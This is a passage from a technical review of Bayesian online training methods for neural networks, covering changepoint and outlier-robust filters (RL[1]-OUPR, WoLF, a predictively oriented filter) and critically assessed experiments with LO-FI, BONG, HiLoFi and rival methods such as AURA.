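The method can therefore forget quickly after a change and slowly at other times. But the gradient step has its own learning rate. One γ also applies to the whole layer, so the method can't forget one class while retaining another.

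Classification also needs an approximation. Titsias and colleagues treat each label as a list of numbers, one per class, with Gaussian noise of a single variance, which keeps the Kalman equations exact. All classes can then share one covariance matrix, so the update takes on the order of Km + m² operations for K classes and m features. They still use class probabilities, estimated by sampling, when they predict a label or adjust γ.

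A hard reset suits abrupt changes. The method that Adams and MacKay introduced in 2007 keeps a separate belief for each possible run length, based only on the data since the supposed changepoint. At each step, the current run either continues or, with a small prior probability κ, ends, and the belief resets to the original prior. Each new observation shifts probability towards the run lengths whose beliefs predicted it well. The method cannot represent slow drift within a run.

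Duran-Martin and colleagues' new rule, RL[1]-OUPR, handles both kinds of change while tracking only one run length. It first computes ν, the probability that the current run continues:

ν = (1 − κ)p₁ / [(1 − κ)p₁ + κp₀]

where p₁ is the probability density that the current belief gave to the new observation, and p₀ is the density under the original prior. With μ₀ and Σ₀ for the original prior, the belief before the update is then:

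- if ν > ε, a mixture with mean νμ + (1 − ν)μ₀ and covariance ν²Σ + (1 − ν²)Σ₀
- if ν ≤ ε, the original prior, μ₀ and Σ₀

The paper's sentence introducing the rule reverses these two cases, but the version here matches its equations and pseudocode. The user sets the threshold ε. With ε = 0.5, the learner resets when a changepoint has a probability of at least 0.5. With ε = 1, it would reset at every step and never learn.

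For example, suppose the one-weight learner started from mean 0 and variance 1, and now has mean 2 and variance 0.1. With R = 1, κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, the next observation has these effects:

| Observation | ν | Mean and variance before the update | Mean after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.997 | 1.99 and 0.10 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 0.74 | 1.48 and 0.51 | 0.65 |
| −2 | 0.20 | 0 and 1 (reset) | −1 |
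| 100 | 0.00 | 0 and 1 (reset) | 50 |

Without drift or forgetting, an observation of −1 would have left the mean at 1.73. The new rule adapts much faster and has no separate setting for the rate of gradual forgetting.

The rule isn't quite Bayesian, though, because it uses each observation twice, first to decide how much to forget and then to update the weights. Titsias and colleagues' method does the same.

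### Combining WoLF with run lengths

The outlier problem is worse in the last row of the table, where one faulty reading of 100 erases everything the learner knew and then pulls the fresh belief to 50. Duran-Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the standard run-length method, with its hard resets, is also prone to false changepoints when an observation is unusual. They address this by using WoLF, with c = 4, to update the belief for each run length.

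The numbers from the last example show why this can help if the learner tracks several run lengths and also applies WoLF's enlarged noise, R/W², when scoring them. A reading of 100 is 98 away from the old regime's prediction and 100 away from the fresh prior's. WoLF discounts both errors heavily, so the reading is now about equally unlikely under both explanations. The probability that the old regime continues stays at about 99 per cent, so the learner keeps its memory.

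When the data really do change to −2, the old regime still has a probability of about 85 per cent after the first observation of −2, but only about 16 per cent after the second. By then the new-regime hypothesis has been updated on the first observation and predicts the second well, while the old regime has predicted both poorly. Waiting for one extra observation slightly delays the learner's acceptance of the change, but lets it ignore the faulty reading.

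This depends on the original prior giving the new regime a reasonable probability. If the weight really jumped to 100, a learner reset to mean 0 and variance 1 would predict the new data almost as badly as one that kept its old belief. WoLF would keep discounting the errors under both explanations, and the data would provide little evidence to distinguish the run lengths. A wider prior would help, but the learner would then start with less information after every reset.

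### Scoring the prediction instead of the weights

Run lengths and outlier weights each describe a particular way for the model to be wrong. Shen and colleagues want a filter that responds sensibly when nobody knows what is wrong, and they get it by changing the loss. The first term of BONG's variational loss averages −log p(y | θ) over the belief q. The predictively oriented filter moves the logarithm outside the average:

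−log [average over q of p(y | θ)]

and keeps the KL term. The usual loss penalises every setting of the weights that predicts badly, which favours a narrow belief. The new one only asks the settings to predict well as a mixture, so a broad belief can win when no single setting fits.

In the one-weight example, an observation of 2 moves the predictively oriented filter to mean 0.68 and variance 0.95, and an observation of 100 moves it to mean 1 and variance 98. WoLF's variance after an observation of 100 is just under 1, because without drift noise WoLF can give an observation almost no weight, but its variance can never increase.

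With the extra variance, later observations determine whether the filter treats a reading as an outlier or a change. If the next observation is 2, the mean moves to about 1.9, so the faulty reading has done little harm. If the readings stay at 100, the mean rises to 11, then 41, then 83. Without drift noise, WoLF would need more than 200 observations to get halfway to 100.

Shen and colleagues prove part of this in general for linear models. Starting from the same belief, their filter never moves the mean further than the Kalman filter does. They also show that, at the Kalman filter's solution, a small increase in the covariance doesn't worsen their objective to first order. With a single weight, this guarantees that their filter's variance is at least as large as the Kalman filter's.

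Their experiments support the distinction between outliers and change. In one, they tracked a simulated object moving in two dimensions, over 500 runs of 1,000 steps. When only the measurements had outliers, WoLF with the inverse multi-quadratic weight had the lowest position error. The new filter did better when the model of the object's motion was wrong, especially when the object's velocity changed abruptly. In a 60-dimensional weather-like simulation whose driving force switched between two settings, the hard-threshold version of WoLF did worse than the plain EKF because it kept rejecting valid observations.

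The new filter has no settings of its own to tune, but it needs an inner loop for each observation and ran 10 to 20 times slower than the Kalman filter. It uses a full covariance matrix, which is impractical for large networks, and Shen and colleagues didn't test it on network weights. They also didn't compare it with run-length methods, so it is unclear whether it handles abrupt changes better than WoLF combined with run lengths.

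## Experiments on artificial streams, real data and decision tasks

Most of the proofs cover a single update of a linearised network, so only experiments can show whether the errors stay tolerable over thousands of updates of a network that has not been linearised. The group ran most of its experiments on small image datasets and simulated streams, where the experimenter decides what changes and when.

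### Image streams

Chang and colleagues tested LO-FI mainly on fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They used the network with 648,010 weights whose memory needs are given above. The group's 2021 subspace method ran on larger networks with about a million weights.

In the static test, Chang and colleagues showed each learner the training images one at a time and tracked its error on separate test images over 100 random trials. They compared LO-FI with two diagonal filters, online gradient descent with one step per image, and gradient descent with a replay buffer, which stores the last ten images for retraining. Rank-10 LO-FI learned fastest per image. Plain gradient descent with the buffer came second and the Adam optimiser with the buffer third, ahead of the diagonal filters and bufferless gradient descent. Results were similar for a convolutional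 network with 421,641 weights.

In two further tests, Chang and colleagues changed the data during the stream. In the first, they shuffled the pixels in a new random order every 300 images, for ten tasks in a row, without telling the learners. A shuffle leaves the labels unchanged but makes most of what the first layer has learned useless. LO-FI had the lowest error on the current task, averaged over 20 random runs; they didn't measure error on earlier tasks. In the second test, they slowly rotated the images over a stream of 2,000, and LO-FI again did best.

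The rotation test is milder than it sounds. The angle follows a random process that pulls it back towards 45 degrees. If this is the standard process of its kind, the paper's settings imply that the angle settles within a few hundred images and then typically strays only 3 or 4 degrees from 45, which is less than the 5 degrees of extra angular noise in the test images. The shuffled-pixel test is therefore much better evidence of fast adaptation.

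The replay buffer is also at a disadvantage because it uses far less memory than LO-FI. Its ten stored images take up 7,840 numbers, while rank-10 LO-FI stores about 7 million. With that much memory, a buffer could hold all 3,000 images of the shuffled stream. A large buffer might still have lost, because retraining on it is slow and images from old shuffles would mislead the network, but these image tests only compare LO-FI with a very small one.

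Chang and colleagues also varied the rank from 1 to 50 and found that the gains levelled off at about 10, on both the static and the shuffled images. This is encouraging because a lower rank requires less computation. But fashion-MNIST has ten classes, and each image adds ten columns to the compressed matrix, so a problem with 1,000 classes might need a higher rank.

LO-FI had less of an advantage elsewhere. When each new task was a new pair of clothing classes, the tasks were so easy that all the methods performed alike. On small tables of regression data from the UCI repository, Chang and colleagues could run the full EKF because the network had only 50 hidden units (601 weights if there are ten inputs). On the one dataset they show in detail, the full EKF learned fastest, followed by LO-FI and then L-RVGA, the earlier sampling-based method that uses the same compressed matrix. On some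 of the other datasets, L-RVGA slightly outperformed LO-FI but took about 20 times as long per example. For a given amount of computing time, LO-FI was more accurate than L-RVGA.

Jones and colleagues designed their experiments to find out which ingredients of BONG matter. They trained a convolutional network with 57,722 weights on the first 2,000 images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and measured how much probability it gave to the correct labels of 10,000 test images. They ran five trials per method, and compared BONG with three alternatives:

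- a single step along the ordinary gradient instead of the natural gradient
- several natural-gradient steps that keep the KL term, as in Khan and Rue's Bayesian learning rule
- several ordinary-gradient steps that keep the KL term, an older method called Bayes by Backprop

They also compared linearising the network with averaging over 100 random samples of the weights. Linearised BONG with the full curvature formula did best. The linearised Bayesian learning rule nearly matched it but was much slower, and Bayes by Backprop generally did poorly. This is decent evidence that dropping the inner loop reduces accuracy only slightly, but weaker evidence for a new algorithm, because the best version, with a diagonal plus low-rank precision matrix, is the existing LO-FI method.

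The MNIST images came from a fixed distribution, and Jones and colleagues left data whose distribution changes to future work. They also describe their models and datasets as relatively small and say that testing at larger scale will be important.

Both papers report that drawing several sets of weights from the belief and averaging the network's predictions often did worse than using the mean weights alone. Passing the drawn weights through a linear approximation of the network worked better, and in Chang and colleagues' tests it could beat the mean weights. The Gaussian belief therefore seems to describe the linearised network better than the real one, perhaps because the filter derives its covariance from the linearised network.

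### Outliers, drift and jumps

To test WoLF, Duran-Martin and colleagues first simulated an object moving in two dimensions, in 500 trials of 1,000 steps. The filter tracked only four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. In one version, the measurement noise had such heavy tails that its theoretical variance was about 200 times the value the filters assumed. In the other, 5 per cent of readings were centred on twice the true position.

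The competitors were the plain Kalman filter and two robust filters that iterate on each observation. One, from Wang and co-authors in 2018, rejects suspected outliers. The other, from Agamennoni and co-authors in 2012, re-estimates the noise. Both did about as badly as the plain filter under heavy-tailed noise, and only the rejecting filter coped with the doubled readings. WoLF did well in both versions, although its hard threshold had some very bad runs with doubled readings. The running times, relative to the plain filter, were:

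| Filter | Heavy-tailed noise | Doubled readings |
|---|---|---|
| WoLF, either weight | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rejects outliers | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Re-estimates the noise | 1.2 | 5.3 |

The researchers chose each method's settings by minimising its error on the first trial, which requires knowing the object's true path. A user with only noisy readings couldn't tune the threshold that way.

Their neural-network test used the UCI datasets and a network with 20 hidden units (241 weights if there are ten inputs). They replaced 10 per cent of the target values with random numbers between −50 and 50 and ran 100 trials. The baseline was online gradient descent, with several Adam steps per example. Only the two versions of WoLF were both faster and more accurate than this baseline. The plain EKF had far larger errors, and the two iterative robust filters, adapted to the network, were much slower.

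The corruption was easy to spot, however. The researchers had rescaled the targets to lie roughly between 0 and 1, so about 98 per cent of the false values were larger than 1 in magnitude. They also scored each method by its median squared error, which doesn't reflect how bad the worst predictions are. The test shows that WoLF can protect a small network from gross errors, but gives little evidence about subtle ones.

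For BONE, Duran-Martin and colleagues compared ways of handling change while keeping the model and the weight update fixed. The main contenders were constant drift, the learned forgetting rate of Titsias and colleagues, hard resets with run lengths, and the new rule, RL[1]-OUPR. Most of the simulated problems have only two or three weights:

| Stream | What changes | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic drift | Two weights follow a sine and a cosine wave for 720 steps | RL[1]-OUPR |
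| Drift and jumps | Two weights drift slightly and have a 1 per cent chance of jumping at each step | Hard resets with more than three run lengths |
| Joined curves | A curve changes shape at each changepoint but stays unbroken | RL[1]-OUPR |
| Heavy-tailed noise | Three coefficients jump occasionally, and outliers are common | Hard resets with WoLF |

The second row is unfavourable to the new rule because the stream is almost constant between jumps, as the hard-reset method assumes. Jumps are 100 steps apart on average, and in that time drift moves a weight by only about 0.1, whereas a jump can land anywhere between −2 and 2. With a single run length, hard resets did worst of the four methods, and with up to three they still did worse than RL[1]-OUPR. With more than three, and the best setting for the probability of a changepoint, they overtook it but used more memory. Under periodic drift,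 where the weights never stop moving, extra run lengths helped hard resets but never enough to catch up.

On the joined curves, RL[1]-OUPR predicted best over 100 trials but detected far fewer changepoints than there were. A competing method detected about the right number but predicted worse. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a method has detected when the data changed.

The heavy-tailed test, with 30 trials, confirms the worry about false changepoints. Until the first real change, about 100 steps in, ordinary hard resets did worse than a filter that didn't allow for change, because outliers kept triggering resets. Adding WoLF mostly fixed this. Duran-Martin and colleagues didn't include RL[1]-OUPR in this comparison, so it doesn't show how well the new rule handles outliers.

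### Electricity demand through a lockdown

In the same paper's test on real data, each method predicts electricity demand an hour ahead from weather readings. The data consist of 31,912 observations from March 2017 to November 2020. The network has two hidden layers of four units each. Duran-Martin and colleagues report seven inputs, which gives 57 weights. They tuned each method on the first 300 observations, about 13 days, and then ran it.

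Around 7 March 2020, the daily cycle in demand largely disappeared, probably because of Covid lockdown rules. Constant drift and RL[1]-OUPR adapted fastest. The hard-reset method, here with one run length, had been resetting about twice a day until then. Afterwards it detected no more changepoints and stopped resetting, so it treated the new data as one long stable regime and adapted less and less. Its gain fell, as in the one-weight example with q = 0. Over the whole period, RL[1]-OUPR had the lowest error.

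Before training, the researchers subtracted a moving average of demand with a half-life of 20 hours and divided by a moving standard deviation. This made the task easier by removing most of any lasting change in the level of demand, so the networks mainly had to adapt to the new daily pattern. The comparison also leaves out gradient descent and standard forecasting models. The results support choosing RL[1]-OUPR over the other three ways of handling change on this one dataset, but they do not show whether any of the four is the best way to forecast demand.

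### Choosing actions

A measure of uncertainty should help most in bandit problems. Unlike in forecasting, where the learner sees the right answer whatever it predicts, a bandit learner sees only the reward for the action it chose, so it has to try uncertain actions to learn about them.

Chang and colleagues turned MNIST into a bandit problem. The agent sees a digit, picks one of ten labels, and receives a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 otherwise. It isn't shown the right label after a wrong guess. The researchers compared three agents over 8,000 steps and five trials. LO-FI with Thompson sampling earned the most reward. LO-FI with a simpler strategy, which picks a random label 10 per cent of the time and otherwise the label it expects to be best, came second. Gradient descent with a replay buffer and the same simpler strategy came last.

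The last two agents explore in the same way, so the gap between them reflects better learning. The gap between the first two is harder to interpret because they explore differently. An agent that picks at random 10 per cent of the time, and is right in a tenth of those cases, can earn at most 91 per cent of the available reward even if it classifies every other digit correctly, whereas Thompson sampling has no such limit. A strategy that explored less as it learned would have been a stronger baseline.

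*Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making*, the first version of the HiLoFi paper, includes a control experiment in which the agent saw the true label after every MNIST image. HiLoFi, LO-FI and the other methods all performed about equally well. They differed only in the bandit version, where the three best methods over ten runs were HiLoFi, LoLoFi (which also compresses the last layer) and a filter that uses one low-rank covariance for the whole network. LO-FI earned less reward than all three.

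The paper's most realistic test uses KuaiRec, a dataset from a video recommendation service whose users' behaviour changes over time. The researchers split each user's history into blocks of ten consecutive videos, and the network predicted how much of a video the user would watch. With Thompson sampling, HiLoFi had the highest average daily reward and the second-lowest running time. LO-FI had about the same reward as the single low-rank filter but took longer. VBLL, a competing method that is Bayesian only in the last layer and retrains on stored data, had a lower reward than HiLoFi.

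(Because the histories are fixed, the agent's choices couldn't change what users watched next. A live recommender influences both its users' tastes and its own future data, which this test leaves out.)

The paper also tests Bayesian optimisation, here the search for the highest point of a fixed, unknown function. On benchmark functions with 2 to 200 inputs, HiLoFi beat most competitors on both speed and final result, though VBLL found better points and the single low-rank filter was faster. The Gaussian process, a standard model for this task that HiLoFi beat, ran with fixed settings and kept only 20 points in memory. The paper acknowledges that tuning these settings during training would improve the Gaussian process's results but take much more computation.

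### Comparisons from outside the group

In September 2026, two papers by other researchers questioned whether a filter should track a network's weights directly. In the first, *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking*, Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues (2026) tested BONG and argued that the main obstacle is the lack of a small set of variables that captures how the best weights change. They also argued that diagonal and low-rank approximations save computation but limit how well the network adapts, and are often still too slow to use with large models in real time.

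Their method, AURA, runs an extended Kalman filter on a short vector, which a second network converts into all the weights of the main network. They train the second network beforehand on recorded streams so that it learns how good weights tend to change over time. AURA resembles the group's 2021 subspace method but replaces the fixed set of directions with a learned nonlinear map.

Gerson and colleagues compared AURA directly with BONG on a neural network that decodes radio signals from three users as a simulated indoor channel changes. Each method received 256 labelled examples at the start, then only six per frame over 150 frames. BONG was run with full, diagonal, and diagonal plus low-rank matrices. AURA made fewer bit errors than all three versions at every signal strength tested, with or without hardware distortion.

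The full-covariance version also did worse than AURA, which counts against weight-space filtering because compression can't explain that result. But unlike BONG, AURA had already trained on other recordings of the same kind of channel. Some of the gap may come from that training rather than from the smaller set of variables. AURA can't be used where no such recordings exist.

Gerson and colleagues also tested AURA on images with gradually changing corruptions. They left out LO-FI and the diagonal filters because running them on the whole classifier would have taken too much computation. They used the last-layer Kalman filter of Titsias and colleagues instead. With 15 labelled images per step, the average error rates over three runs were:

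| Dataset | AURA | Gradient descent | Last-layer Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-C (digits) | 1.6% | 4.5% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C (photographs, 10 classes) | 14.3% | 22.4% | 27.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C (photographs, 100 classes) | 26.7% | 33.2% | 32.4% |

The Kalman filter performed worse than plain gradient descent on the first two datasets, possibly because the corruptions degrade the features computed by the hidden layers, which a filter that updates only the last layer can't correct. HiLoFi also updates the hidden layers, so these results don't show how it would have performed.

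In the second paper, *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation*, Wright, Jing and colleagues (2026) object that treating all the weights as one state vector produces a very high-dimensional filter. They instead treat the network's layers as the time steps. A forward pass carries means and covariances from layer to layer, and a backward pass corrects each layer's weights in turn.

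This takes no less computation for wide networks. By Wright and colleagues' formula, updating a layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs takes on the order of 3 × 10¹³ operations, about 100,000 times LO-FI's figure for its whole 648,010-weight network. They list poor scaling with width as a limitation and suggest low-rank approximations. They also acknowledge that their method lacks a principled model of drift, which is built into the state-space approach.

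Their experiments compare the method with gradient descent and two similar layer-by-layer methods, KBNN and TAGI, but not with any of the filters from Murphy's group. The most ambitious experiment adapts a pretrained vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulation, they rotated the robot's frame of reference by 18 degrees after every 60 training examples. Their method succeeded at 79.8 per cent of pick-and-place attempts, compared with about 63 per cent for KBNN and TAGI and 49 per cent for gradient descent with replay.

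The large model stayed frozen, and all the learning took place in a small add-on network that corrects its output. This network has two hidden layers of seven units each, and 168 weights if its only input is the seven-number movement command. A full EKF covariance matrix for it would have only about 28,000 entries, so the memory problem that led to LO-FI doesn't arise at this size.
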